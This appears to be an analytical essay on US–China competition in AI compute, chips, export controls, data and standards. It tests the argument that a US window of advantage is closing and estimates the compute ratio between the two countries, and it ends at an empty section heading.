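# US–China competition in AI over compute, chips, data and technical standards: testing the claim that a window of advantage is closing

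## What the two countries are competing over

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic strength and military power. They compete largely over the inputs a developer needs to build or sell a model, which include computing power, the chips that provide it, and data for the model to learn from. They also compete over technical standards, the shared specifications that let one company's products work with another's. Many American officials, companies and think tanks argue that the United States leads in the inputs and has only a few years to make its lead last.

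### What the chips do

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train it, a developer feeds in examples, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The first and most compute-intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts.

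A rough calculation shows why one chip, or even a thousand, will not do. In October 2023 a US executive order (since revoked) told developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had reached when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) appeared. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a 16-bit number format. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that the run achieves 30 percent of that speed. A single H100 would then need

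10²⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or more than 10,000 years. Fifty thousand of them would finish in about eleven weeks, provided that they could exchange partial results quickly enough to work as one machine. The links between chips therefore matter a good deal. When US rules first barred the H100 from China, Nvidia designed a version for Chinese customers, the H800, with slower links to other chips, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts.

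The final training run for a released model accounts for only a fraction of what a developer spends on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies for Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI. Final runs took about 10 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, about 12 percent at Z.ai and about 23 percent at MiniMax. The latter two are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. The sample is small and the estimates have wide error bars, but a developer evidently needs many more chips than its published training runs alone would require.

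Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less compute per use than training it. But a popular service handles requests from millions of people, and by early 2024 inference already accounted for most AI compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Compute per request has grown since then because newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A developer may therefore have enough chips to train one good model but too few to serve it to a mass market.

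Who runs a model depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through a website or a programming interface. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their strongest models to themselves. Open-weight models still need chips, but whoever downloads the model pays for inference.

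### From a chip design to a data centre

No country makes an advanced AI chip entirely by itself at the scale that the largest developers want. The main steps, and the companies that dominate them, are these:

| Step | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Huawei | United States; China |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon, Canon | Netherlands; Japan |
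| Manufacture | TSMC; SMIC | Taiwan; China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron; CXMT | South Korea; United States; China |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; Alibaba, Huawei | United States; China (with sites in many other countries) |

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factory. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs the Ascend line, the most prominent Chinese alternative. Both need software that can lay out billions of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing), and American firms lead in that software. Washington can therefore restrict its sale to China through export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods abroad. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces those rules, told the software makers they would need a licence to sell to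 China. BIS dropped the requirement in July, the Congressional Research Service reports, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. China has its own hold on the supply chain. It processed 99 percent of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023, according to *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

A finished design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips. US rules restrict whom TSMC may supply, even though it is not an American company, because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, which practically every advanced foundry uses. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to any firm that made chips for Huawei. Huawei has since gradually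 turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, still found processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI.

The chips a foundry can make depend on its lithography machines, which print circuit patterns by shining light through a mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer features, so more transistors fit on each square millimetre. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship one to China. SMIC uses DUV machines instead. It can still print fine features by exposing the same layer several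 times (multipatterning), but each extra exposure slows production, raises the cost and adds a chance of error. American controls on these machines would achieve little if the Netherlands and Japan, which also makes DUV equipment, did not cooperate, and the Biden administration negotiated terms with both.

The processor also needs fast memory. A chip has to reread the model's weights from memory to produce each new piece of an answer, so a fast processor sits idle if its memory is slow. High-bandwidth memory supplies data faster by stacking memory chips and placing the stack next to the processor, with thousands of very short wires between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large processor dies (pieces of silicon) and eight memory stacks in one package. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes some. CXMT, China's largest memory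 manufacturer, was still building up its production in 2026.

Finally, the chips go into a data centre, which supplies electricity, cooling and network connections. The host country partly controls this step, because it grants the building permits and connects the site to the grid. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. The company using the chips often neither owns nor hosts them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains. Chinese companies likewise rent chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China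 from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A ban on shipping chips to China does not cover this remote access, because the chips never enter the country.

### Putting different chips on one scale

Some AI chips are many times faster than others, so analysts convert each stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total rated processing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

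The unit measures a chip's rated speed, but performance in real work also depends on memory and software. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has roughly half the H100's arithmetic speed but similar memory bandwidth, so it counts as about half an H100 even on tasks limited by memory bandwidth. The unit can also overstate a chip's performance, since a chip with immature software may reach less of its rated speed. The number of chips is uncertain too, because companies do not consistently disclose it. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals for sales span a factor of about two.

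### Data and technical standards

Data is harder to count than chips, partly because each stage of training needs a different kind. Pre-training takes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw text, much of it from the internet. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation says these stages need millions of curated examples and millions of tasks with solutions or practice environments. Some of this material now comes from other models. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. That is one company's account of a competitor, but it illustrates how data can pass between the two countries without any chip shipments.

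Companies and governments agree on formal technical standards in standards bodies, while de facto standards arise because most people use the same product. CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for Nvidia's chips, is a de facto standard. Years of AI code depend on it, so a developer who moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt that code to Huawei's system, CANN, and find out what no longer works. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them. Such a standard can keep customers buying from the same supplier even when a rival's hardware would do. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government accordingly lists standards, along with hardware, models and software, among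 the things it wants American firms to export to allies.

### A short timeline of plans and controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* interprets the restrictions as an attempt to cut China off from the best chips and the means of producing substitutes, while preserving some revenue for American firms by leaving weaker chips on sale. Nvidia responded with chips just under the limits, including the H800, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* closed that gap in October 2023. A further round in December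 2024 added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. In 2025 Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, but by August it had approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the chip. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would also allow sales of the stronger H200, and in January 2026 BIS moved some chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. On 16 November 2026 BIS introduced rules on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in third countries.

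## Stating the closing-window argument so that it can be tested

Much of the case for the latest American controls rests on the claim that the United States must act before its chance to secure a lasting lead passes. This closing-window argument comes in several versions, and few writers spell out every step. Most versions need five premises:

1. The United States has a large lead over China in compute.
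2. Compute largely decides which country has the best models.
3. The lead, or the chance to use it, will pass within a few years.
4. Whoever leads at that point keeps a lasting advantage, including over the rules and standards that other countries adopt.
5. Action now can preserve the lead at an acceptable cost.

Chip counts and model test scores bear directly on the first two premises. The other three are partly forecasts, and the last also involves a value judgement, because people disagree about how much lost trade or friction with Beijing would be acceptable. The conclusion follows only if all five are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) on all five being true.

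The list also leaves it unclear why a lead held in 2028 or 2030 would last if the current American lead is fragile enough to disappear in a few years. Some supporters answer that AI will take over AI research, so whoever is ahead when that happens will improve its models faster than anyone behind. Others argue that such a lead would last because customers rarely replace a data centre or a government software system once they have paid for it.

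### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The most detailed recent version of the argument is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which has a stake in the outcome. It divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption (who puts AI to use across business and government), global distribution (whose chips and models the rest of the world uses) and resilience (who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval). Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects the most capable models to drive the other three. But it allows that better models would not guarantee lasting leadership, because China could make up for weaker ones by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

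Anthropic argues that all of this depends on compute. Models have improved predictably as developers used more of it, and developers also need it to serve customers. Clever algorithms cannot make up for a shortage, because finding them requires experiments that run on chips. As models do more of the research themselves, a developer with more chips will in effect have more researchers. Anthropic concludes that a compute advantage grows into "a durable lead in AI itself".

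The company expects transformative AI, which it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028, and it describes two scenarios for that year. In the good scenario, Washington has closed the routes by which Chinese developers get American chips and model outputs. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match the American models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Chinese firms find few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

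In the bad scenario, Washington has left those routes open or loosened its rules. Chinese models trail American models by only a few months, and China gets more out of them by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in poorer markets with older chips. They can spare those chips because American ones, whether bought under licence, smuggled or rented abroad, serve Chinese customers at home.

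The lead of 12 to 24 months is a target. Anthropic puts today's lead at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. The model gap in the bad scenario is therefore roughly the same as today's, and Anthropic mainly fears losing the chance to enlarge it. (The announcement accompanying the paper also mentions Chinese firms "even overtaking America", which does not happen in the scenario.) Anthropic wants a larger lead for two main reasons. It thinks the Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI to automate repression that until now has required many human enforcers. It also expects a close race to push developers in both countries into releasing models without proper safety testing.

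Anthropic makes three recommendations. It wants tighter controls and larger enforcement budgets to stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres, and sales through loopholes in the rules on chipmaking machines. It wants Congress to make clear that "distillation attacks", meaning distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts, are illegal. It also wants American developers to share evidence of these attacks with one another and the government. Finally, it wants the government to promote American AI abroad.

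Anthropic would gain commercially from all three. It sells access to closed models and competes with Chinese developers, whose models are often cheaper and free to download. Those developers would be weaker competitors if they had less compute and could not learn from Claude's outputs, and export promotion would help Anthropic sell its own models. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because China is a large potential market for its chips. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, Jensen Huang, who headed Nvidia until November 2026, has argued that tighter controls would only speed up China's drive for self-reliance. These interests are a good reason to look for evidence that neither company supplied, though they do not show that either company is wrong.

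### The same urgency with other remedies

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, worry less about leaks than about delays in building American data centres. About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, and 14 percent were in China. They call this lead fragile because power shortages, slow permits and local opposition could delay construction in the United States, while China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity and can override objectors. They propose faster permits and grid connections at home, plus a loose coalition of democracies that would host data centres, pool capital and secure critical minerals.

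Their financial model is good evidence that speed matters to investors, but little evidence of a deadline set by China, because China is not among the ten countries it compares. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also put China's output of AI chips in 2025 at only 1 to 4 percent of the American figure, and note that China already has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. Its extra electricity will not help it catch up until it has more chips.

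*The Closing Window to Win, Part I* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, another American think tank, argues that the window will close when Chinese factories can make enough AI chips to supply foreign data centres. Export controls currently keep Chinese firms from making enough even for their home market. Once they can export in volume, the paper argues, they will repeat their success in telecommunications equipment and electric cars, and customers will stay with whoever sold to them first. To show how hard it is to switch suppliers, the paper cites Britain's 2020 ban on Huawei's 5G equipment and estimates that replacing the equipment takes $650 million and seven years of work.

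The foundation proposes exporting the whole American "stack" of data centres, chips, models and applications, with government finance, before Chinese firms scale up. It counted only five deals for AI applications backed by the US Export-Import Bank, worth $8 million in all, and none for high-performance computing. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted much of this programme. The paper assumed that the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme that sorted countries into three tiers of access to American chips, would remain in force, but the Trump administration announced its repeal on 13 May 2025, six days after the paper appeared. The 5G example fits some parts of the stack better than others, because replacing a national network takes years, while a company can often swap one AI model for another by changing a few lines of code.

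John Villasenor, an engineering professor, argues in Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) that the United States has no meaningful overall lead to protect, because two countries only months apart are "for all practical purposes in a dead heat". In his view, the closing window is the United States' chance to avoid falling behind. He points out that nobody measured the American lead in months when Trump visited Beijing in 2017, and that another decade at current rates would put China in front. His remedy is to attract foreign talent. About two in three Silicon Valley tech workers were born overseas, and Villasenor says he now receives far fewer enquiries from prospective graduate students abroad, though he admits this is only an anecdote.

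A lead of six months is effectively a tie if models are improving slowly, but it could matter a great deal if they gain as much in that time as they once did in several years.

The remedies also take different amounts of time to work. A graduate student who arrives in 2027 may do their best research in the 2030s. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to first operation, so a project approved in late 2026 would open around the end of 2028. A new export rule can take effect on the day the government publishes it. If the window does close in 2028, new construction and new immigration rules will mostly come too late, leaving export controls and the faster kinds of export promotion.

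### Strategic opportunity in Chinese official texts

Chinese official documents also describe a period of opportunity that must be used well, but the opportunity is China's. In 2002 Jiang Zemin, then the Communist Party's leader, told its congress that the first twenty years of the century were a period of strategic opportunity, in which China could concentrate on development. China's State Council applied the idea to AI in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which opens with the aims of seizing a "major strategic opportunity" and building "China's first-mover advantage". The State Council acknowledged that China was behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It wanted to draw level with the leading countries by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025, on the way to its goal for 2030.

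More recent texts give more weight to risk. Xi Jinping told the 2022 congress that China had entered a period in which opportunities exist alongside risks and challenges. *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), the basis for the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, repeats this formula. The Central Committee sees opportunity in a new technological revolution and a shifting international balance of power, and danger in protectionism and "hegemonism", its usual word for American dominance. It calls on the Party to "seize the strategic initiative", but presents this as one stage of a modernisation programme that runs to the middle of the century.

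Commentators have interpreted the finished plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, differently. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" and quotes a researcher who contrasts the plan with the worry, five years earlier, about catching up. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both readings are compatible with the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, which finds that the plan emphasizes using AI across the economy and not only frontier innovation. If Beijing's main aim is widespread use, a 12-month lag at the frontier would hurt it less than Anthropic supposes. But public plans are written for a vast audience of officials, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese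 leaders privately intend for their best models.

### Why "better now than later" is dangerous reasoning

Scholars of international relations have long studied this reasoning, mostly as a cause of war. In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera describes windows of opportunity, when a state has an advantage that will fade, and windows of vulnerability, when it faces a danger that will grow. Both tempt a state to strike early and cut diplomacy short. Van Evera adds that leaders often see windows that do not exist. Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is a standard example. The United States had imposed an oil embargo to restrain Japan, but the embargo and a huge American naval building programme convinced Japanese leaders that their position would get worse with every month they waited.

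James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) explains why two states may fight even though both know that a peaceful bargain would leave them better off. In a simplified version of his model, they divide a prize worth 1 every year, and the winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good. The rising state would win with probability p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. The declining state would pay a one-off cost c to fight, and it values next year's prize at a fraction δ of this year's. It fights now if

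δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.6, δ = 0.9 and c = 2. The prize is worth 10 over all future years, so the declining state expects 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 from fighting now. If it waits, the rising state can give it all of this year's prize, worth 1. From next year, the rising state has to concede only what the declining state could then expect from a war, which is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, or 1.8 in this year's terms. Peace therefore offers the declining state at most 2.8, less than the 5 it expects from fighting. The rising state would promise more today, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

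Robert Powell showed in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that the same mechanism lies behind several other explanations of war, and that the key factor is a large, rapid shift in power. If p₂ were 0.32 in the example, the left side of the inequality would be negative and the two states could settle.

Export controls are not war, and none of the American writers above proposes going to war. But if transformative AI would shift power suddenly, neither Beijing nor Washington could credibly promise not to exploit a decisive lead. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing. That may be true once the advantage exists, but in Fearon's model the danger comes earlier, while the side that expects to lose ground can still act to prevent it. China could, for instance, withhold rare earths or threaten the Taiwanese factories that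 make Nvidia's chips.

It is also unclear which country is the declining one. By Anthropic's own figures, the American advantage in compute is growing, which in Fearon's model would give China the motive to act early.

### If the compute gap is widening, what is closing?

Anthropic writes that the compute gap "appears to be widening", and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That estimate compares only the two companies' new chips, and omits both the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use and all the American chips that Chinese developers buy, smuggle or rent. News reports differ on whether Chinese models are catching up. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described major Chinese advances in July. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat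 as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

One possible answer is leakage. However few chips Huawei makes, Chinese developers can gain on American ones if they train on smuggled or rented American chips and on the outputs of American models. Anthropic was still making this argument in July, when *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported its warning that unauthorised distillation was letting Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly. The explanation is plausible, but it becomes impossible to refute if every good Chinese model counts as proof of a leak, because no model could then count against the premise that compute decides who leads. A fair test needs independent estimates of leakage, and must then check whether Chinese models fall further behind after Washington stops it. Ahmed's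 report fits the leakage account because it links the expected slide to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, although it is a forecast.

Looser American policy could also shrink the lead. Rhodium Group compares compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese firms in any country. In one scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces its controls strictly and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200.

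| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through US cloud providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement, no H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

US policy changes the 2030 ratio by a factor of more than three if Chinese production falls short, but by less than two if it succeeds. Even in the least favourable case, the United States would have three times as much as China. Such a window has no fixed closing date, because much of the narrowing would result from US policy choices. Anthropic comes close to saying this when it describes the task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage".

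The remaining answer is the arrival date of transformative AI. On this view the ratio need not shrink, because the window closes when AI reaches a point that locks in the ranking. For many who hold this view, that point is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without people. Rhodium Group considers the fundamental question to be whether this would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. The expected date has already moved. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing of 2026 or 2027 in January 2025.

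Much of the argument's urgency depends on that date. Leaks and loose rules can explain why the American lead is smaller than it might be, but Washington could tighten its rules in 2026, 2028 or 2030. Delay does some harm in any case, because chips that reach Chinese developers this year will keep running for several more years. But that harm builds up gradually and would not by itself make 2026 the "breakaway opportunity" that Anthropic takes it to be.

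## Counting the computing power each side can use

Recent estimates of the US lead over China in compute range from about 5:1 to more than 20:1, mostly because analysts count different things or count at different dates. The estimates vary this much even though chips are physical goods with only a handful of sellers, which should make a large US lead in compute the easiest of the five premises to check.

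### Owned, located or used

Suppose Oracle, an American cloud company, owns a building full of Nvidia chips in Malaysia and rents it to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Those chips count as American by owner, Malaysian by location, and Chinese by user.

Owners are the easiest to identify, because chip companies report their sales and big buyers disclose much of their spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses these records to work out who owns Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, and their share had fallen over time. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any chips those companies rent abroad.

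Counting by location roughly doubles China's share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a dataset that combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. In that dataset, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself), or about 7 to 1. The Federal Reserve (2025) gives shares of 74 and 14 percent, or about 5 to 1, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues use nearly the same numbers. But the Federal Reserve's figures cover only the AI supercomputers that researchers had identified, an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. A sample that small could easily be skewed, especially if Chinese owners are less willing to publicise their clusters.

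Use is harder to estimate, because cloud companies rarely disclose who rents what. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for five American developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
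| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure has the strongest evidence because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI converts this into chips using Nvidia's specifications and an assumed mix of chip models. As a check, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) applies plausible rental prices to OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16 billion and reaches a broadly similar answer. The range for Google DeepMind is much wider because Google does not say how it splits its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and the systems that choose what to show people online.

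The explorer covers no Chinese developers. *Why America Wins*, a 2025 essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, roughly estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, a ratio of at least five to one.

How a country distributes its chips among developers matters because each model is usually trained by a single developer. The AI Futures Project argues that success depends on the compute concentrated in a single project, and that China could catch up, or even lead, by concentrating its chips better than the United States does. Pooling its chips could give China the larger total, since OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together may have had the use of 2.8 million. But a national project that used all the Chinese chips would leave none to serve customers, whereas OpenAI's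 total includes the chips that serve its customers. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for inference. The Chinese chips are also of many makes and are spread across many buildings and several countries, so they could not easily work as one machine.

### A worked example for the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The five big American owners held 71 percent, or 14.2 million. This is only a rough stand-in for the American total, because it leaves out smaller owners such as SpaceX but includes chips that the five rent to foreign customers. Chinese companies held a little over 5 percent, or about 1.1 million, so the starting ratio is 13 to 1.

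ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives figures for the missing sources of Chinese computing power. Chips from smaller Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, add about 0.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's ownership count does not cover. Smuggled chips add about 0.45 million, and chips rented abroad add about 1.0 million. If American companies own the rented chips, those chips must also be subtracted from the American total.

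| Chinese chips counted | China (millions) | United States (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei | 1.1 | 14.2 | 13 to 1 |
| Plus chips from smaller Chinese designers | 1.3 | 14.2 | 11 to 1 |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.8 | 14.2 | 8 to 1 |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 | 13.2 | 5 to 1 |

The last two steps are by far the least certain. ChinaTalk used Monte Carlo simulations to estimate the number of rented chips and the number smuggled in 2025. For each unknown, such as the size of a data centre, the analyst chooses a plausible range. A computer then picks a random value from each range, adds the values up and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is, if the ranges were sensible. News of a single alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro raised the median smuggling estimate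 for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for the Chinese total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, which would put the final ratio between about 8 to 1 and 3 to 1. Using Epoch AI's higher median for smuggled chips, 660,000, would change the ratio little by comparison, but rented compute could change it a great deal. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million, although the upper figure is everything available to rent and King thinks the lower one is more likely. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told TIME that the best metrics are numbers we don't have. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

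Two cross-checks give the middle estimate some support. A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, worked backwards from the compute that Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after both had finished. A reader commenting on the article cited a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what an H100 performs in the 16-bit format. If the official was using that format, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million in the third line of the table.

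The premise of a large American lead therefore held at the end of 2025 on any of these counts. The size of the lead depends mainly on renting, which Washington has just moved to restrict. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the November rule on remote access has hit Chinese developers at the same time as a crackdown by their American rivals. If the rule stopped all renting, the ratio in this example would return to about 8 to 1.

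### Why the published ratios differ

Most other figures fall between the rows of that table. Parrack (2026) gives 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. The writer Dan Wang gives roughly 7 to 1 in *America and China*, an essay published by Freedom Frequency in November 2026. King projects that Chinese companies will own less than 5 percent as much compute as American ones in 2026, a ratio of more than 20 to 1, but this excludes the rented chips that King's article is about. Adding smuggled and rented chips changes the ratio by more than the difference between Parrack's figure and Wang's, so that difference doesn't mean either is wrong.

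Comparisons can also mislead when the figures come from different dates. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so comparing a Chinese figure from June with an American one from the previous December will overstate China's relative position. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them, more than all the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025 in the example above.

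The data also change after publication. On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The error was 5 percent of the total, but about as large as Chinese companies' entire legal stock. On 30 April Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data. Because of these changes, the 5 percent figure from early April is not directly comparable with a Chinese share from the later data.

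### Counting chips from orbit

Most of these totals are based on sales records. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) instead starts from the buildings of one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images of the site for Epoch AI.

Cottier and Bye first had to work out which buildings held AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but AI servers draw more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space and need far more cooling. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so they excluded it. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment in the other two zones.

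Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so a building's cooling equipment indicates roughly how much power its servers can draw. From the type, size and number of the cooling units, Cottier and Bye estimated that the four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. They also looked for signs that the equipment was running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured ghost images around the fans, which meant the fans were turning. They concluded that three buildings were running and that the fourth would start by December.

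Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. On that assumption, the running buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. If each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, and each 910B as less, the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

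Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, or about 12 percent at the top of the confidence interval. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. They searched widely for other large Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed it.

The study is valuable because it depends much less than the other estimates on what companies choose to disclose. However, its conversion of power into chips still relies on Huawei's estimated sales, and would be wrong if the racks were half empty or held something else. It also compares only one site in each country. China could have many medium-sized data centres and a national gap smaller than 14 to 1, as the location data suggest. For a single very large training run, though, the size of the biggest sites matters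 more than the national total.

### Rated speed and useful speed

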